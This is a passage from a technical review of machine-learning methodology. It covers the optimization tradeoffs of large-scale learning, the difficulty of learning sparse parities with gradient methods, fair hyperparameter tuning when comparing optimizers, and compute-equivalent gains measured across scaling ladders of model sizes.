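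*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) adds computing time to the analysis. It splits a trained model's excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, into three parts. Approximation error arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the best predictor. Estimation error arises because the learner fits a finite sample instead of the whole population. Optimization error arises because the learner stops before it has found the best fit to the sample.

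When data is limited but time is plentiful, the learner can run any sound optimizer until the optimization error is negligible, so the choice of optimizer affects only how long training takes. When time is limited, fitting more precisely leaves less time to process additional examples.

Bottou and Bousquet compared several optimizers, including batch and stochastic gradient descent. Batch gradient descent goes through all m examples before each update of the d parameters, so a step takes about md operations. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters after a single random example, which takes about d operations. To bring the training error within a tolerance ρ of its minimum, the batch method needs about κ·ln(1/ρ) steps and the stochastic method about νκ²/ρ, where κ is the ratio of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest and ν measures the noise in gradients from single examples.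 The stochastic method is clearly worse at minimising a function, because making the tolerance ten times tighter multiplies its steps by ten but adds only a fixed number of steps to the batch method.

The following figures assume a million examples, 100 parameters, κ = 10 and ν = 100, with the unknown constants in the formulas set to one.

| Tolerance | Batch steps | Batch operations | Stochastic steps | Stochastic operations |
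|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 4.6 billion | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 69 | 6.9 billion | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.000001 | 138 | 13.8 billion | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

The batch method is 72 times faster at the tightest tolerance, but that much precision is of little use. The estimation error is about (d/m)·ln(m/d), or 0.0009, in the most favourable case that Bottou and Bousquet consider, so tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to a millionth only lowers the sum of the optimization and estimation errors from 0.0019 to 0.0009.

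If each method is limited to a billion operations, the stochastic method reaches a tolerance of 0.001 and a total error of 0.0019. The batch method can complete its 69 steps only if it discards all but about 145,000 examples. This raises its estimation error to 0.005 and its total error to 0.006, about three times that of the stochastic method.

The stochastic method's advantage grows if the estimation error falls more slowly with data. In the least favourable case analysed, the batch method's total time grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the target for the combined error, while the stochastic method's still grows as 1/ε. But the number of operations the stochastic method needs also grows with κ². If κ were 1,000 instead of 10, the stochastic method would need 10 trillion operations to reach a tolerance of 0.001, and the batch method only 690 billion. With these numbers, the two methods need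 the same number of operations when κ is about 70.

A stochastic method that corrects each step for the loss's curvature needs about ν/ρ steps of d² operations each. The total here is a billion operations, regardless of κ. However, the analysis assumes that the curvature at the solution is already known.

Bottou and Bousquet compare upper bounds, which are not always close to actual running times, and they warn that constants matter a great deal in practice. They also assume that the loss has a single minimum and that the model is linear in its parameters. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption, but developers still train them with stochastic gradients, usually averaged over a small batch.

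### Parities and gradient methods

Gradient methods improve a model by making small changes that reduce its error, so they rely on a partly correct answer scoring better than a wrong one. In the switch puzzle, partly correct answers score no better than wrong ones. A guess that contains nine of the ten controlling switches predicts the bulb correctly half the time, the same as a coin toss.

Theorists study this difficulty with the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. An algorithm in this model can request only averages over the whole population, such as how often a guess is right, and not individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is an average of this kind. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one query can noticeably test only about 1/τ² parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and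 colleagues, 2022) reports that an algorithm therefore needs on the order of n^k queries when the answers have a constant level of noise, even though about k·log n examples contain enough information to identify the switches.

Gaussian elimination is not subject to this bound because it works with individual examples, but it requires every label to be correct. If even a small share of the labels are wrong, combining equations spreads the errors. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that, with such errors, no known algorithm avoids an exponent that grows in proportion to k. This barrier is only conjectured, but several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

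Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural networks come near the n^k limit. They trained fifteen network configurations on puzzles with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, stochastic gradient descent found the exact solution within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. The exponent was higher on larger puzzles, so the small cases understate how quickly the number of steps grows.

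The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues ruled out lucky random guessing as the explanation, because guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of their million repeated trials did.

Barak and colleagues traced the success to a slight difference in size, at the start of training, between the gradient for a switch that matters and the gradient for one that does not. In the case they analysed, this difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting the difference takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With 50 switches and k = 3, that is about 2,500 examples, ignoring constants. During training, the weights on the right switches grow steadily while the loss hardly moves. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or higher for almost all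 the time before success. Comparing two methods by their loss halfway through such a run would therefore not show which was closer to the solution.

Edelman and colleagues extended the analysis to four resources: the number of parameters r, the number of training steps T, the precision of the gradients and the probability of success δ. Gradient training fails on some parity unless

r·T / (τ²·δ) > ½ · (number of possible sets of k switches)

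Since 1/τ² is roughly the number of examples, more of one resource can make up for a shortage of another. With 100 switches, of which 6 matter, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets. For an even chance of success, a network with 10,000 parameters and 100 training steps needs at least about 300 examples. A network with 1,000 parameters and the same number of steps needs at least about 3,000. For a 5% chance of success, the minimum is a tenth as large. Meeting the bound is necessary but does not ensure that training works.

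Edelman and colleagues also proved that making a network wider, with more neurons in a layer, can reduce the number of examples it needs. In their construction, each neuron starts out connected to s randomly chosen switches. If these include all k that matter, the neuron can identify them from far fewer examples than a neuron connected to every switch. When s is smaller, such neurons are rarer, so the network has to be wider. For k = 4, halving s requires 16 times as many neurons and an eighth as many examples. By contrast, networks whose internal features barely change during training need of order n^k examples, however wide they are and however long they train.

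In about 200,000 training runs, with network widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples, wider networks generally succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. This contradicts the common expectation that a larger model will overfit a small dataset. Networks with barely enough data needed many more steps, and many fitted the training examples long before they could predict new ones. In some narrow networks, the success rate fell as the dataset grew.

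The same changes helped on some real problems. On 16 tabular benchmarks, wider networks generally did better, and sparse initial connections sometimes helped too. Some of these networks outperformed tuned random forests, a decision-tree method that is often hard to beat on such data. Edelman and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Later work has narrowed the gap between proven lower bounds and what training achieves. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) showed that a variant of stochastic gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry needs about n^(k−1) examples, which matches a known lower bound. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, derived a similar trade-off for an idealised model of training, in which the number of examples times the network's "effective width"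 has to be about n^(k−1). Effective width counts how many substantially different functions the neurons compute, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count for little more than one. About k neurons are enough to represent the solution once it is found. Much of the extra width is therefore useful only for finding the solution, and the size of the finished solution is a poor guide to the resources needed to learn it.

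The statistical query model, however, allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the noise in real training comes from randomly drawn examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that bounds from the model therefore do not strictly apply to ordinary stochastic gradient descent and are sometimes too pessimistic. Other researchers had even built a highly artificial network that learns parities by stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai and Shamir instead analyse the standard algorithm directly. They prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, it cannot learn a continuous relative of parity with two-layer networks unless the number of examples grows faster than any power of the number of inputs. This strengthens the evidence that such problems are hard for stochastic gradient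 descent, at least for the networks and data they cover.

### Worst cases, averages and hidden constants

Some of the best-known negative results in learning theory concern worst cases. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each either on or off. They proved that no efficient algorithm can always determine whether some setting of the weights fits a given set of examples, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof relies on specially constructed examples and a network of fixed size, so it does not rule out efficient training on typical data or with a larger network.

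The difficulty of a learning problem can also depend on whether the learner can choose its examples. A halfspace is a rule that classifies by a weighted sum, as naive Bayes and logistic regression do. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding a nearly optimal halfspace when the labels follow no particular rule and every combination of n binary inputs is equally likely. The best earlier algorithm took time n raised to a power that grew with the desired accuracy. If the learner can choose inputs and request their labels, Neeman's algorithm takes time polynomial in n with a fixed exponent, plus a term that depends only on the accuracy. With random examples alone, its running time is essentially the same as the earlier algorithm's.

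David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that no algorithm beats another on unseen inputs when results are averaged over every possible labelling, with each counted equally. Suppose an input consists of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct labels for five. The other three can be labelled in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, any learner gets an average of 1.5 of the three right. The same reasoning applies to larger problems. Most of the possible labellings have no pattern, though, and people don't collect data to learn them. One algorithm can still be better than another on the problems people care about, but any such ranking depends on the choice of problems.

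Even results that suit the problem can mislead at practical sizes, because statements such as "order log d" omit constants. If one method needs 1,000·ln d examples and another needs d, where d is the number of features, the second needs fewer examples until d reaches about 9,100.

These theorems differ from practice most in how they describe the data. The parity results assume random switch settings, which look nothing like photographs or text. Vicente observes that nobody can write down equations for how pixels and objects are distributed in natural images, and that without such equations theorists can offer few sharp guarantees about learning from those images. Researchers therefore estimate scaling laws by fitting curves to measured losses, or test methods on puzzles whose size they can control.

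## Experiments that tune every method equally

A method's measured loss depends partly on the settings researchers chose for it. Researchers adjust a new method's settings many times while developing it, then often compare it with a baseline that uses settings from an older paper. If the new method wins, the extra tuning may be the whole reason. This can happen without bad faith, because developing a method requires trying out settings. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of tuning, researchers have to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. When they have done so, many published gains have shrunk or reversed.

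### Rankings that changed after more tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two newer designs that had better published results. They gave all three the same number of parameters and tuned each with an automatic search program, which ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per word, so lower is better. On a small standard collection of text, earlier papers had reported a perplexity of 69.0 for an LSTM with 28 million parameters and 65.4 for the newer recurrent highway network with 24 million. After tuning at 24 million parameters, the LSTM reached 58.3 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM improved much more, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well.

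The confound is even clearer on a second collection. With settings tuned for the first collection, the LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3, worse than both newer designs (75.6 and 69.8), whose settings were tuned for the second. When the LSTM's settings were also tuned for the second collection, its perplexity fell to 65.9, better than both. On a third collection, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally well.

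In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of seven versions. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a worse version could beat a better one if it was tuned more. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently beat an early one, the non-saturating GAN. However, the Wasserstein GAN's best scores were better than the non-saturating GAN's on all four image collections, clearly on two.

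Some published rankings of optimizers are doubtful for a mathematical reason. Momentum, a simple optimizer, moves each weight according to a running average of its gradients. Adam also divides each weight's step by a measure of how large its gradients have been, plus a constant ε that is usually small. If ε is set very large, the divisor is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like momentum. A perfectly tuned Adam therefore cannot do worse than momentum, yet several studies had ranked Adam below it.

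Choi, Shallue and colleagues (*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, 2019) traced the contradiction to settings, including ε, that those studies had left at their defaults. They first reproduced the published rankings and then widened the hyperparameter search. In one case the differences between optimizers disappeared, and in another Adam went from performing worse than momentum to performing better. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so no single default could have suited them all.

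*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared fifteen optimizers on eight fairly small tasks, with tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 trials and more than 50,000 training runs in total. No optimizer was best on every task. Running several optimizers with their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as spending the same effort on tuning one.

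### The expected best result after n trials

In random search, a researcher picks settings at random, trains a model, records its score on held-out data and repeats. The best score never falls as trials are added, so it means little unless the number of trials is also reported. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials.

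The formula follows from a simple fact about maximums. The best of n independent scores is at most v only if all n of them are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n, where V is the score of one random trial. The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n. Multiplying by v and adding up over all possible scores gives

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)

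Researchers can estimate these probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the curve requires no extra training.

Suppose method A scores 0.95 in one trial in ten and 0.80 otherwise, while method B always scores 0.88. The probability that all n of A's trials miss the good settings is 0.9^n, so A's expected best score is 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.9^n. This is 0.815 after one trial, 0.878 after seven, 0.885 after eight and 0.949 after 50. B is therefore better in expectation for up to seven trials, and A is better from eight onwards. A paper that reported only the best of 50 trials would rank A first, although B would be the better choice for a team that can run only five.

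Dodge and colleagues found a crossing of this kind when they ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network to classify the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. Their best scores were close, at 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

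They also used the curve in reverse to estimate how much tuning a published result had probably needed. For one well-known question-answering model, random search took 55 trials, or 18 days on one chip, before the expected best score matched the published one. The original paper had not reported such a search. In another comparison, the published score for a new method corresponded to about 20 trials, and that for its simplest baseline to about two.

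Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula allows the same recorded trial to be drawn more than once, and repeated draws can't raise the best score. Averaging the best score over groups of n different trials removes the bias. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands, which show whether there were enough trials to separate two curves, and reports advantages to plotting the median best score instead of the mean. Using the median can slightly change where two curves cross. In the example, A has a 52% chance of finding its good settings within seven trials, so its median is already ahead of B's at seven.

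### Eleven optimizers for language models

Many papers have introduced optimizers said to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested how much of this speedup remains after careful tuning. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of training data. The Chinchilla amount is about 20 tokens per parameter and comes from a 2022 estimate of the best use of a fixed compute budget.

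Several papers claimed large speedups over a poorly tuned AdamW baseline, whose settings came from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. That improvement is as large as most of the speedups claimed for rival methods.

Their own tuning had three phases:

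1. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through all the settings repeatedly until nothing helped. They did this in six combinations of model size and data, with models of up to 520 million parameters.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with model size or data, and tuned only those in six further combinations. AdamW had four such settings and Muon had one, the learning rate.
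3. They fitted formulas that predict the best settings from the model size and the amount of data, and used them for the models with 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

Each speedup is a compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, counted in training tokens and calculated from a curve fitted to AdamW's loss at each model size.

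No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The largest speedups came at the smallest model size, from optimizers that, like Muon, update a whole matrix of weights together. The best optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 300 and 520 million parameters, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where Muon was no longer clearly ahead of NAdamW, a slight modification of AdamW. The speedups at 1.2 billion parameters made no visible difference on ordinary benchmarks. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten tests and Muon 67.0%.

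A 1.1-fold gain in tokens saves no time if each step takes 10% longer. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good code kept the extra time per step of matrix-based optimizers below 10%. The decline with model size is less certain than the 1.4 limit because it depends heavily on a few runs at the largest size, and the formula used to choose their settings was checked only for AdamW. Li and colleagues also found that Muon still helped image generators with 15 billion parameters when compared at equal steps.

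The study also shows why copying settings from one optimizer to another is unfair. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a rival optimizer. Small tuning errors also mattered. In one experiment, doubling the learning rate from its best value erased the lead that Soap, a matrix-based optimizer, had over MARS, a modified AdamW.

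Tuning the baseline carefully does not always make a comparison fair. The paper that introduced Sophia reported a twofold speedup over AdamW after tuning AdamW's learning rate. But the software used in the experiments did not fully shuffle the training data, and Wen and colleagues found that this greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

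### A second benchmark with a different ranking

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), from about the same time, also tuned each optimizer separately, training 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 chip-hours. At the largest model size, 720 million parameters, the best methods were MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradients to AdamW. Wen and colleagues, however, had found that MARS was slower than Muon and Soap.

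| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch, smallest models | at least 400,000 | 16,000 to 262,000 |
| Tokens per batch, 720 million parameters | not tested | about 1 million |
| Peak learning rates for mid-sized models | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Leading methods | Muon, Soap, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different batch sizes, which they attribute to different hardware. They had 128 chips working in parallel, which only large batches can use fully. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used mostly one to eight powerful chips, for which smaller batches can be a better choice. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix both reduce noise by combining gradients from different steps, so these two methods should do best with small batches.

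This explanation fits only part of the evidence. Semenov and colleagues report that, on the same model, MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and ranked second with their largest, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. AdEMAMix did well at every batch size, but Wen and colleagues did not test it, so the studies cannot disagree about it. At 720 million parameters, the batch sizes were similar and MARS still came out ahead.

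Tuning is the remaining possible explanation for the disagreement, and Wen and colleagues also mention it. Semenov and colleagues tuned each method at one length of training and mostly reused the settings for longer runs, and for larger models they relied partly on what they had learned from smaller ones. Wen and colleagues searched more learning rates at 520 million parameters, preferred higher ones, and gave Muon a separate learning rate for the part of the model that represents individual tokens. Either group's choices could have favoured the methods it ranked highest. Settling this would require running both protocols on the same models and data, but the disagreement shows that two careful groups can tune every method and still rank them differently.

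### How much of Muon's new weight decay survives tuning

In *Tune the Baseline First* (November 2026), Xin measured how much of the gain from a modified version of Muon came from tuning. Standard Muon keeps weight decay constant, while the modified version, which Apte proposed earlier in 2026, lowers it during training in step with the learning rate. Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models with both versions, first using the same learning rate and weight decay for each, taken from a formula that Microsoft AI had fitted to its own models.

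With the shared settings, the modified version was better by 0.035 bits per byte at the smallest size, equivalent to using 1.52 times less compute. When Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay together for each version, the difference fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the compute saving fell to a factor of 1.03.

This happened because the shared settings shrank the weights far too strongly. The product of the learning rate and the weight decay matters most, and its best value was about a fifth of the shared value for the constant version and about a quarter for the modified one. The modified version applies 27% less decay over a whole run, so it partly corrected the mistake. Lowering the constant version's weight decay also corrected it.

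The small advantage that remained was consistent, since the modified version won in all four pairs of repeated runs. It also grew with model size:

| Active parameters | Gain with shared settings | Gain after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The table uses a simpler search that varied only the product and that Xin could run at all three sizes. This is why the first row has a gain of 0.0036 instead of 0.0026.

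The last column exaggerates the trend. The surviving share doubled partly because the gain with shared settings shrank, as those settings were less unsuitable for larger models. If that gain had stayed at 0.0350, the share at the largest size would have been 15%. The gain after tuning grew by about 43%, but the two larger sizes had only one run per setting, and some of the best values lay outside the range Xin searched. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards, so the growth may not continue.

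Xin also tested whether settings can be predicted from smaller models. A formula fitted to the two smaller sizes overestimated the best product at the third size by 30% to 50%. Using the predicted values would have worsened the result by up to 0.002 bits per byte, about two fifths of the gain the experiment was designed to measure. For differences this small, researchers have to tune again at each size.

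### Methods that claim faster training

Tuning also includes the learning-rate schedule. Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss usually drops noticeably when they do. A model halfway through its schedule therefore looks worse than it would if its developers had planned to stop there.

Suppose a baseline takes ten hours to complete its schedule, and a new method completes the same number of steps in eight hours with the same final loss. At eight hours, the baseline's learning rate is still high because its schedule is set for ten. With an eight-hour schedule, the baseline might have reached the same loss by then, so the new method may not save two hours.

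Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in several papers on faster training. They retested six methods on two older language models, BERT and T5, with fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. Every method, including the baseline, had a schedule that ended when its budget ended. To compare runs from different machines, they multiplied the number of steps by the time one step takes on a chosen reference machine.

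The six methods were of three types. Layer stacking and layer dropping save work by using only part of the network. Layer stacking starts with a shallow model and copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips random layers. Selective backprop and RHO loss choose which examples to learn from. Lion and Sophia are optimizers.

Most of the claimed gains disappeared. Layer stacking did best. On a test of following instructions, T5 scored 38.9 after 6 hours of training with layer stacking, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours the baseline was slightly ahead, 39.5 to 38.9. Kaddour and colleagues concluded that no method improved on the baseline's test performance with a 24-hour budget. Layer stacking did average 1.1 points more than the baseline on one set of tests for BERT, but the baseline's own results varied by about that much between runs.

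The two methods that select examples must process extra data to choose them, which could explain their failure. To check, Kaddour and colleagues ran them again without counting the time spent on selection. RHO loss, which would have taken 5.3 times as long with that time included, then had a slightly lower loss than the baseline but did worse on the language tests. Selective backprop still had a higher loss, so selection time was not the only problem. However, the experiments used one chip and models of at most about 220 million parameters, and a method that fails there could still help in a much longer run.

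The same effect can reverse a ranking of optimizers during a single run. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compares seven optimizers on a model that generates text by filling in masked characters. Schedule-Free AdamW, which has no final phase of lower learning rates, had the lowest loss from step 7,500 to step 25,500 but finished last after the other six lowered their learning rates.

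### Equal trials, equal compute or equal effort

These experiments define equal tuning in different ways. The simplest rule gives every method the same number of trials. This disadvantages a method with many settings, because good combinations make up a smaller part of its search space. In the earlier example, suppose A scores 0.95 when one setting falls in the best tenth of its range. If a second setting also has to fall in its best tenth, only one trial in a hundred succeeds, and A needs 76 trials instead of 8 to overtake B.

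Bolatov and colleagues gave each of their seven optimizers the same number of trials, 100 on two tasks and 50 on two others. MARS becomes identical to AdamW when one of its extra settings is zero, so a complete search that included zero would have made it at least as good as AdamW. On the masked-text task it was clearly worse, at 1.853 bits per character against AdamW's 1.815. Either the search excluded the right values, or the trials, each a fifth as long as a full run, failed to identify them. Lucic and colleagues accept that equal numbers of trials put methods with many settings at a disadvantage. They consider this fair because anyone who adopts such a method has to search through its settings too.

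Giving every method equal compute is different from giving every method the same number of trials when some methods' trials need more compute. In the sentiment experiment, a trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics chip, so ten trials of the network took about as long as 250 of logistic regression. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of standard tests for optimizers, recommends equal computational budgets, particularly when the methods have different numbers of settings. Equal compute removes the advantage that a slow method gets from equal trials, but it helps a method with many settings only if its trials also take little compute.

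Researchers can reduce the compute each trial takes by tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a large one. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) searched 365 combinations of settings for each optimizer on models with 50 million parameters, then trained models with 2.7 billion. Sophia had one more important setting than AdamW and Lion, so the team tested fewer learning rates for Sophia to keep the totals equal. Even with equal tuning, the best optimizer depended on the measure. Sophia reached the lowest loss, Lion used the fewest chip-hours and AdamW did best on the final benchmarks.

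Expert effort is the hardest to equalise because much of it takes place before the first recorded trial. Someone who knows method A well might halve the range of each of its two settings without excluding any good values. One trial in 25 would then succeed, and A would need 19 trials instead of 76. A record of the trials would not show why A needed fewer. Choi and colleagues admit that they could not easily quantify the effort behind their search ranges, which drew on experience with particular models.

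This hidden effort can favour either new or established methods. Schlotthauer and colleagues suspect that inventors tune their own method better because they understand it better. Dodge and colleagues point out that popular methods benefit from years of shared experience about which values work. A new method with few users may therefore look worse in a neutral comparison than it would after a few years of use.

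Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer without a fixed budget, until changing any single setting no longer helped. This suits a laboratory that will use far more compute on the final run than on tuning. But the comparison leaves out the compute used for tuning, so it doesn't reflect Muon's advantage of having only one setting to retune at each new scale, compared with four for AdamW. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues for counting that compute, since an optimizer that is easy to tune is more useful in practice. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) objects that comparisons based on random search give tuning too much weight and make optimizers look worse than they are in practice. The AlgoPerf benchmark's rules specify tuning budgets, which avoids this dispute.

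A comparison with unequal tuning can still be useful if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, because, as Dodge and colleagues observe, more tuning for the winner would not change the result. If a new language model beat the LSTM of Melis and colleagues after 50 tuning trials, the win would be convincing, since the LSTM had about 1,500. If the new model lost, the cause could be either its design or too little tuning.

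## Experiments repeated at several model sizes

Careful tuning makes a comparison fair at one model size, but developers usually want to choose a method for a much larger model that they can train only once. They therefore repeat the comparison on a series of smaller models, called a scaling ladder, to see whether the gain holds, grows or shrinks as the models get larger.

### Fitting the baseline's curve and inverting it

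A ladder comparison takes four steps:

1. Train the baseline at several sizes and record the compute C and the final loss L of each run.
2. Fit a scaling law, here written L = A·C^(−α) + E, by adjusting the coefficient A, the exponent α and the floor E until the curve passes as close as possible to the results.
3. Train a model with the new method, using compute C′ and reaching loss L′. Rearrange the baseline's formula to find the compute at which the baseline would reach the same loss, which is (A/(L′ − E))^(1/α). Divide this by C′ to get the compute-equivalent gain.
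4. Repeat step 3 at each size.

Suppose the baseline's fitted curve is L = 2·C^(−0.1) + 1.5, with C in units of 10^18 FLOPs, and a new method gives the losses in the third column.

| Compute | Baseline's loss | New method's loss | Compute the baseline would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.762 | 2.720 | 140 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.502 | 2.470 | 1,390 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 2.296 | 2.270 | 13,980 | 1.40 |

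The gain in compute is steady even though the difference in loss shrinks from 0.042 to 0.026, because each further reduction in loss requires more compute from the baseline. In the last row, the baseline would need more compute than any of its runs used, so that estimate assumes the curve continues past the data.

### Microsoft AI's ladder

Microsoft AI made most of its design decisions for MAI-Thinking-1 by repeating experiments at several model sizes, reasoning that the benefits of new ideas and datasets often diminish as compute grows. It used eight sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The number of layers determines everything else about a model, including its width, so each model is a scaled-up copy of the next smaller one.

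Within an experiment, every model gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. Otherwise the larger models might get less data per parameter, and the curve would mix the effects of size and data ratio. A model with 2.6 billion active parameters is about 7 times as large as the smallest one and takes about 51 times as much compute.

The loss on the vertical axis is a weighted average over nearly 40 private test sets, with half the weight on code. The weights matter because a change can help some subjects much more than others. When the company raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 1,024, the gain was about 1.41 on general knowledge, 1.13 on multilingual text and 1.35 on the weighted average. It chose 512 experts, with a weighted average gain of about 1.19, to keep the model efficient to train and run.

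Accepted changes become part of the baseline for the next round of tests, so each new idea has to beat the company's best current recipe. This avoids the poorly tuned baselines used in many published comparisons. The order of testing can still affect the outcome, since an idea that failed against an early baseline might have improved a later one.

There is also a large gap between the ladder and the final model. Most architecture experiments used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the final model's main training phase used about 865. The company's comparison of expert layouts stopped at 2.6 billion active parameters. At 150 tokens per parameter, a run of that size takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the final model's main phase.

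### A lower coefficient or a better exponent

Whether a gain survives such a jump depends on which part of the curve the new method changes. Suppose both methods have the same floor, the baseline's reducible loss is A·C^(−α) and the new method's is A′·C^(−α′). The gain when the new method uses compute C is then

(A/A′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If the new method's exponent is 0.055 and the baseline's is 0.05, the second factor is C^0.1, so the gain rises by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute and doubles over a thousandfold increase.

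The same arithmetic shows that a small error in an estimated exponent can greatly distort a comparison after extrapolation. Suppose two methods are equally good and both have an exponent of 0.05, but researchers estimate one of them as 0.055. If they extrapolate to a thousand times more compute from a point where the two curves agree, they will predict a twofold compute advantage that does not exist, even though their predicted loss will be only about 3.5% too low.

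Some fits to language models set the loss floor to zero and give exponents as small as 0.05. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that, at an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute. This is a linear approximation, and the exact figure is closer to 50%. A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore create or hide a gain of the size that most optimizer papers report.

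Small experiments sometimes show different exponents. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) includes a test of AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on five small transformers. The fitted exponent was 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD, so ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 5% with AdamW and 1% with SGD. Each run used a constant learning rate and the same 100,000 steps. The result is weak evidence about differences between modern optimizers, which are much smaller.

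### Whether the gains of new optimizers last

In a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, Muon's gain over AdamW fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters. If the gain kept falling at that rate, Muon would lose its advantage with only about six times more compute. Several later papers have investigated whether the decline is real and, if so, whether a better method can prevent it.

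*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) changes how Muon controls the size of the weights. A weight matrix has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Modern networks rescale the numbers passing between layers, so for many matrices only the direction affects the output. An update of a given size turns a short arrow more than a long one. Weight decay limits the arrow's length, so it indirectly determines how quickly the network learns. The paper's method, Hyperball, fixes the length of both the matrix and the update, so the learning rate alone sets the angle of each turn.

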